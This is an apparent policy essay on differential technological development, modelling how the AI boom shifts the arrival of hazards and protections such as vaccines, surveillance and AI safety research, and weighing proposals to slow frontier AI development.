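*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applied this to whole portfolios of research. The paper suggests that governments and other funders delay or halt technologies that increase a risk, and favour three kinds that reduce it. The table explains each kind, with examples mostly from Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which is partly based on that paper.

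| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without changing the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

The code locks also show that a safeguard can be in place for years before it works. American officers resented the locks and, according to Sandberg, may have set the codes to all zeros.

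Differential technological development requires funders to predict what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The order in which technologies arrived in the past often seems to have been accidental. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

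### A change of order that nobody chose

The gap between private and social returns especially affects protective research, because much of its value lies in preventing disasters, which nobody can easily charge for. For example, an AI company that hires a statistician away from tracking influenza doesn't have to compensate the people harmed by a slower warning of the next epidemic.

Suppose that without the boom, a hazard would arrive in year 6 and the protection against it in year 8, leaving people exposed for two years. The boom brings the hazard forward to year 5 because it pays for tools that make the dangerous work easier. It also takes staff from the protective work, which now finishes in year 9. People are then exposed for four years instead of two. If each year of exposure carries a 2% chance of disaster, the total chance rises from about 4% to 8%.

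Now suppose AI tools also cut the time needed for the protective work by 40%, from nine years to 5.4. The gap would shrink to 0.4 years, and people would be safer than without the boom, even though the protective field lost staff.

That happy result depends on AI speeding up the protective work much more than the dangerous work. If c is the cut in the time the protective work takes, and h is any further cut in the time the dangerous work takes, then:

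gap = 9(1 − c) − 5(1 − h)

With c at 40%, the gap is back to two years once h reaches 32%. The table shows this case and some others.

| | Hazard arrives | Protection arrives | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Boom, no help for protective work | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| AI cuts protective work by 40% | 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| AI cuts protective work by 40% and dangerous work by 32% | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2 |
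| AI cuts both by 40% | 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| AI cuts only the first four years of protective work by 40% | 5 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

The last row matters for anything that needs trials in people. If trials that AI can't shorten take five of the nine years, cutting the other four by 40% saves only 1.6 years.

The example also leaves out the AI tools that would have existed without the boom. If those tools cut the protective work by 30%, from eight years to 5.6, the protection would arrive before the hazard does in year 6. With the boom, the protection arrives slightly sooner, after 5.4 years, but the hazard is already there.

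### Vaccines and disease surveillance

Vaccines look most like the last row of the table. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is making new hypotheses almost free, while testing them in the physical world costs about as much as before. They work at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious reason to play down what AI can do for science. They also note that trial volunteers are in limited supply, and that AI could make recruitment harder by producing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients.

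Slow trials are worrying because a weapon could be ready before the vaccine against it. A vaccine has to be shown to be safe for millions of healthy people before anyone can use it, and attackers don't run such trials. AI tools that speed up design therefore cut a larger share of the weapon's development time than the vaccine's, unless production or another practical step delays the weapon.

Disease surveillance requires no such trials, so AI should help it sooner. Suppose a network takes ten days to identify a new virus, seven to collect and transport samples and three to analyse them. If AI makes the analysis instant, the warning comes three days earlier. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, there would be half as many cases at that point.

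But surveillance also needs the statisticians and servers that AI companies are bidding for. If the network loses its only data specialist and has to process samples weekly instead of daily, the average sample waits about three days longer, which cancels the gain. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have left vaccine or surveillance work for AI, so we don't know which effect is larger. The fall in early-stage biotechnology funding would delay some vaccines whether or not the AI boom caused it.

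### AI safety research

AI safety research tries to ensure that AI systems behave as intended and that people can control them. It competes with AI development for the same people much more directly than biology does. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more are moving. These people can switch between the two kinds of work within a company in weeks, whereas a chemist would need years to retrain for either.

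The boom probably increases the number of safety researchers, because it draws more people into AI as a whole. But whether safety methods are ready before the systems they are meant for also depends on the number of safety researchers relative to other AI researchers. Suppose 200 of 2,000 AI researchers work on safety, and the boom doubles the total to 4,000 but lowers safety's share from 10% to 7%. Safety research grows to 280 people, so it isn't crowded out, but the number of people making AI more capable for each person making it safer rises from nine to about 13. Safety methods may then be less likely to be ready in time, even with 80 more people working on them.

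Headcounts can be misleading here because some safety methods work on many generations of models, and researchers can study some dangers only once a capable model exists. Developers also do a good deal of safety work to make products that customers will trust.

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once they had it, it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. On that view, the boom might improve the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg describes the same argument as a reason for a cautious but speedy approach, and says that AI safety researchers still dispute it. The argument works only if the AI is safe when it arrives, so it can't justify drawing people away from safety research.

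### When losing researchers makes people safer

The boom may reduce risk if it slows down fields that create hazards. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published their results in an open journal. Sandberg's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen dangerous properties, such as spreading more easily. Its supporters hope to learn how to prepare for such pathogens, but accidents and misuse are obvious risks.

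If the boom drew people and money mainly from work of this kind, it could delay the hazard in the example from year 6 to year 8 and the protection only from year 8 to year 9. That would shorten the gap between them from two years to one.

AI companies don't choose recruits this way, however. The same virologists often work on both dangerous viruses and vaccines, so if a laboratory closes for lack of staff, both kinds of work may stop. Sandberg also warns that AI-supported genomics and automated laboratories could make dangerous biology accessible to more people. If causing harm takes less expertise, having fewer experts in a field does less to reduce the risk.

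### Can anyone steer this?

Inventors and officials have been badly wrong about what technologies would do. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that some cases are much easier to predict. Anyone who compared the energy in nuclear and chemical reactions could see that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive. Technologies are also easier to predict when they improve in small steps or spread slowly, as cars did. And people who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance can often agree on what would make it safer. I find this convincing for vaccines but much less so for AI, because Sandberg himself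 says general-purpose technologies are the hardest to predict.

Many technologies also serve both attack and defence. Bostrom treats an advance that helps both equally as neutral for security. In the example, a tool that saved each side a year would leave the gap at two years, but the hazard would arrive a year sooner.

It can be hard to tell whether a discovery helps attackers or defenders, as encryption shows. Sandberg's clearest example of successful differential development is encryption that can resist quantum computers, which cryptographers are developing before such computers can break today's codes. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but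 cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. If they can repair the standards before an attacker benefits, the discovery will have helped the defence.

One way around this problem is to fund narrower technologies. Biotechnology as a whole can be used for both protection and harm, but better screening of synthetic DNA orders mostly helps catch people who order something dangerous. Current screening compares orders with lists of known pathogens, and Sandberg wants research into methods that go further.

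Rivals are harder to deal with, because a delay works only if everyone capable of developing the technology joins in. Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out a dangerous project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of laboratories grows.

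The same arithmetic makes protection easier. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of backing a neglected vaccine, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and the world may need only one. This is a good reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing down hazardous ones. Sandberg adds that researchers usually welcome new funding and resist losing it, but that the approach fails in zero-sum situations. If the supply of researchers is fixed, faster vaccine work means slower work on something else, and whoever loses out will object.

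### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that wants more protective research has to find people to do it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how readily scientists change topics for money. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and invites applications. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the amount on offer and how close the subject was to their earlier work.

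Similarity to the subject mattered far more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Even a small change of direction required substantial funding. That fits the pivot penalty, since scientists who expect their work to suffer will want something in return.

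An earlier draft of Myers's paper estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract doesn't repeat the figure, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

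If the estimate is about right, moving 100 scientists would cost an extra $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the NIH budget. That is affordable, but each scientist would make only a small shift. The draft's figures imply an ordinary grant of about $330,000, so the same money could pay for around 300 more grants to scientists who already work on the subject, if that many had good projects.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

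These results don't show how scientists respond to job offers from AI companies. A research grant pays for staff and equipment, while a company can offer a scientist several times her salary. That might persuade a virologist to change topic even if more research funding wouldn't.

### Matching the remedy to the shortage

Targeted grants help when a lack of money is holding back protective work. They should help most in neglected subjects with enough trained people in related fields, and Sandberg thinks unglamorous subjects are often good candidates. If trained people are scarce, much of the money will go into higher pay, as it did in the American defence build-up of the 1980s. For vaccines, funding trials may save more time than funding new designs, because AI is already making designs cheaper.

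Sustained support for a protective technology can work very well. Governments and companies backed solar power when it was far too expensive to compete. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. But vaccine trials don't get cheaper with practice the way mass-produced solar panels do. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

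**Public computing** helps laboratories that have people and data but can't afford servers. It could quickly help disease surveillance and university research on the safety of large models, but it wouldn't help a clinical trial that is short of volunteers. General access would also help both dangerous and protective work, so a programme meant to change the order in which technologies arrive has to reserve time for particular uses on new or existing public machines.

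**Training and immigration** increase the supply of people. Students are easier to steer than established scientists, so a fellowship tied to vaccine research or AI safety may achieve more per dollar than paying a professor to change topic. But training is slow. In the example, the hazard arrives in year 5, before a student who starts a six-year doctorate now would finish. She could also join an AI company afterwards.

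Immigration brings in people who are already trained, which clearly benefits a country that wants its own vaccine industry. But a virologist who moves from Brazil to Boston adds to the world's protection only if she gets more done there or would otherwise have left the field.

### Slowing frontier AI

All those measures are meant to make protection arrive sooner. Slowing AI development would instead delay a hazard, which helps even when nobody knows what is slowing the protection down.

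On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed using American law to slow AI development, though he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Developers would have to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and submit to testing, and the government could block the training or release of a model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety had not kept pace. Parekh reports that the rules would cover only companies with the most advanced models or models close to them.

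Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait on its own. Its safety and security researchers can use a new model during the wait, but those trying to make future models more capable can't. This is differential technological development on a very small scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

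Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 180 days and then has to wait before starting on the next. A 14-day wait would make each generation take 8% longer, a 60-day wait 33% and a 90-day wait 50%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models in the meantime.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If two generations of models each lost the full 90 days while Chinese companies carried on, a six-month lead would be gone. Amodei proposes combining the slowdown with export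 controls on China and safety talks.

Amodei's rivals say they want limits too. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day, arguing that developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. They then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But a company gives up little by endorsing a limit that doesn't yet constrain it, and VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept getting stronger.

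Some critics think the plan regulates too much, and others think it regulates too little. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Limiting the rules to frontier companies partly addresses his objection, since a small firm adapting a model for hospitals would be exempt, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost. The exemption also covers smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which safety advocates consider a risk in their own right.

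Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) thinks Anthropic's safety standards fall far short of what is needed. Amodei hopes a leading company with good practices will get the others to improve theirs, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic makes its rivals race harder by racing itself, and that it could set an example from second place. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) responded to the September essay by objecting to industry self-regulation and noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf's objection better supports letting a public body set the pace than leaving the pace alone, and the November plan does rely on law.

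Slowing AI could also delay the tools that protective research depends on. In the earlier example, suppose a slowdown moves the hazard from year 5 to year 5.5, but AI then shortens the protective work by only 25% instead of 40%. The protection would arrive after 6.75 years, and the gap between the hazard and the protection would grow from 0.4 years to 1.25. A slowdown could therefore make people safer from AI but less safe from a new virus. Amodei's proposed wait partly avoids this problem because it restricts using a new model to build a better one, but not using it in medicine. Blocking a model's release would also keep it from vaccine researchers, unless regulators gave them early access.

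A slowdown would not send many physicists back to physics either. AI companies would still have customers to serve and data centres to fill, and Anthropic has kept the staff it moved off capability work. The plan regulates how the companies use their staff and chips, but they could still hire more people and buy more chips.
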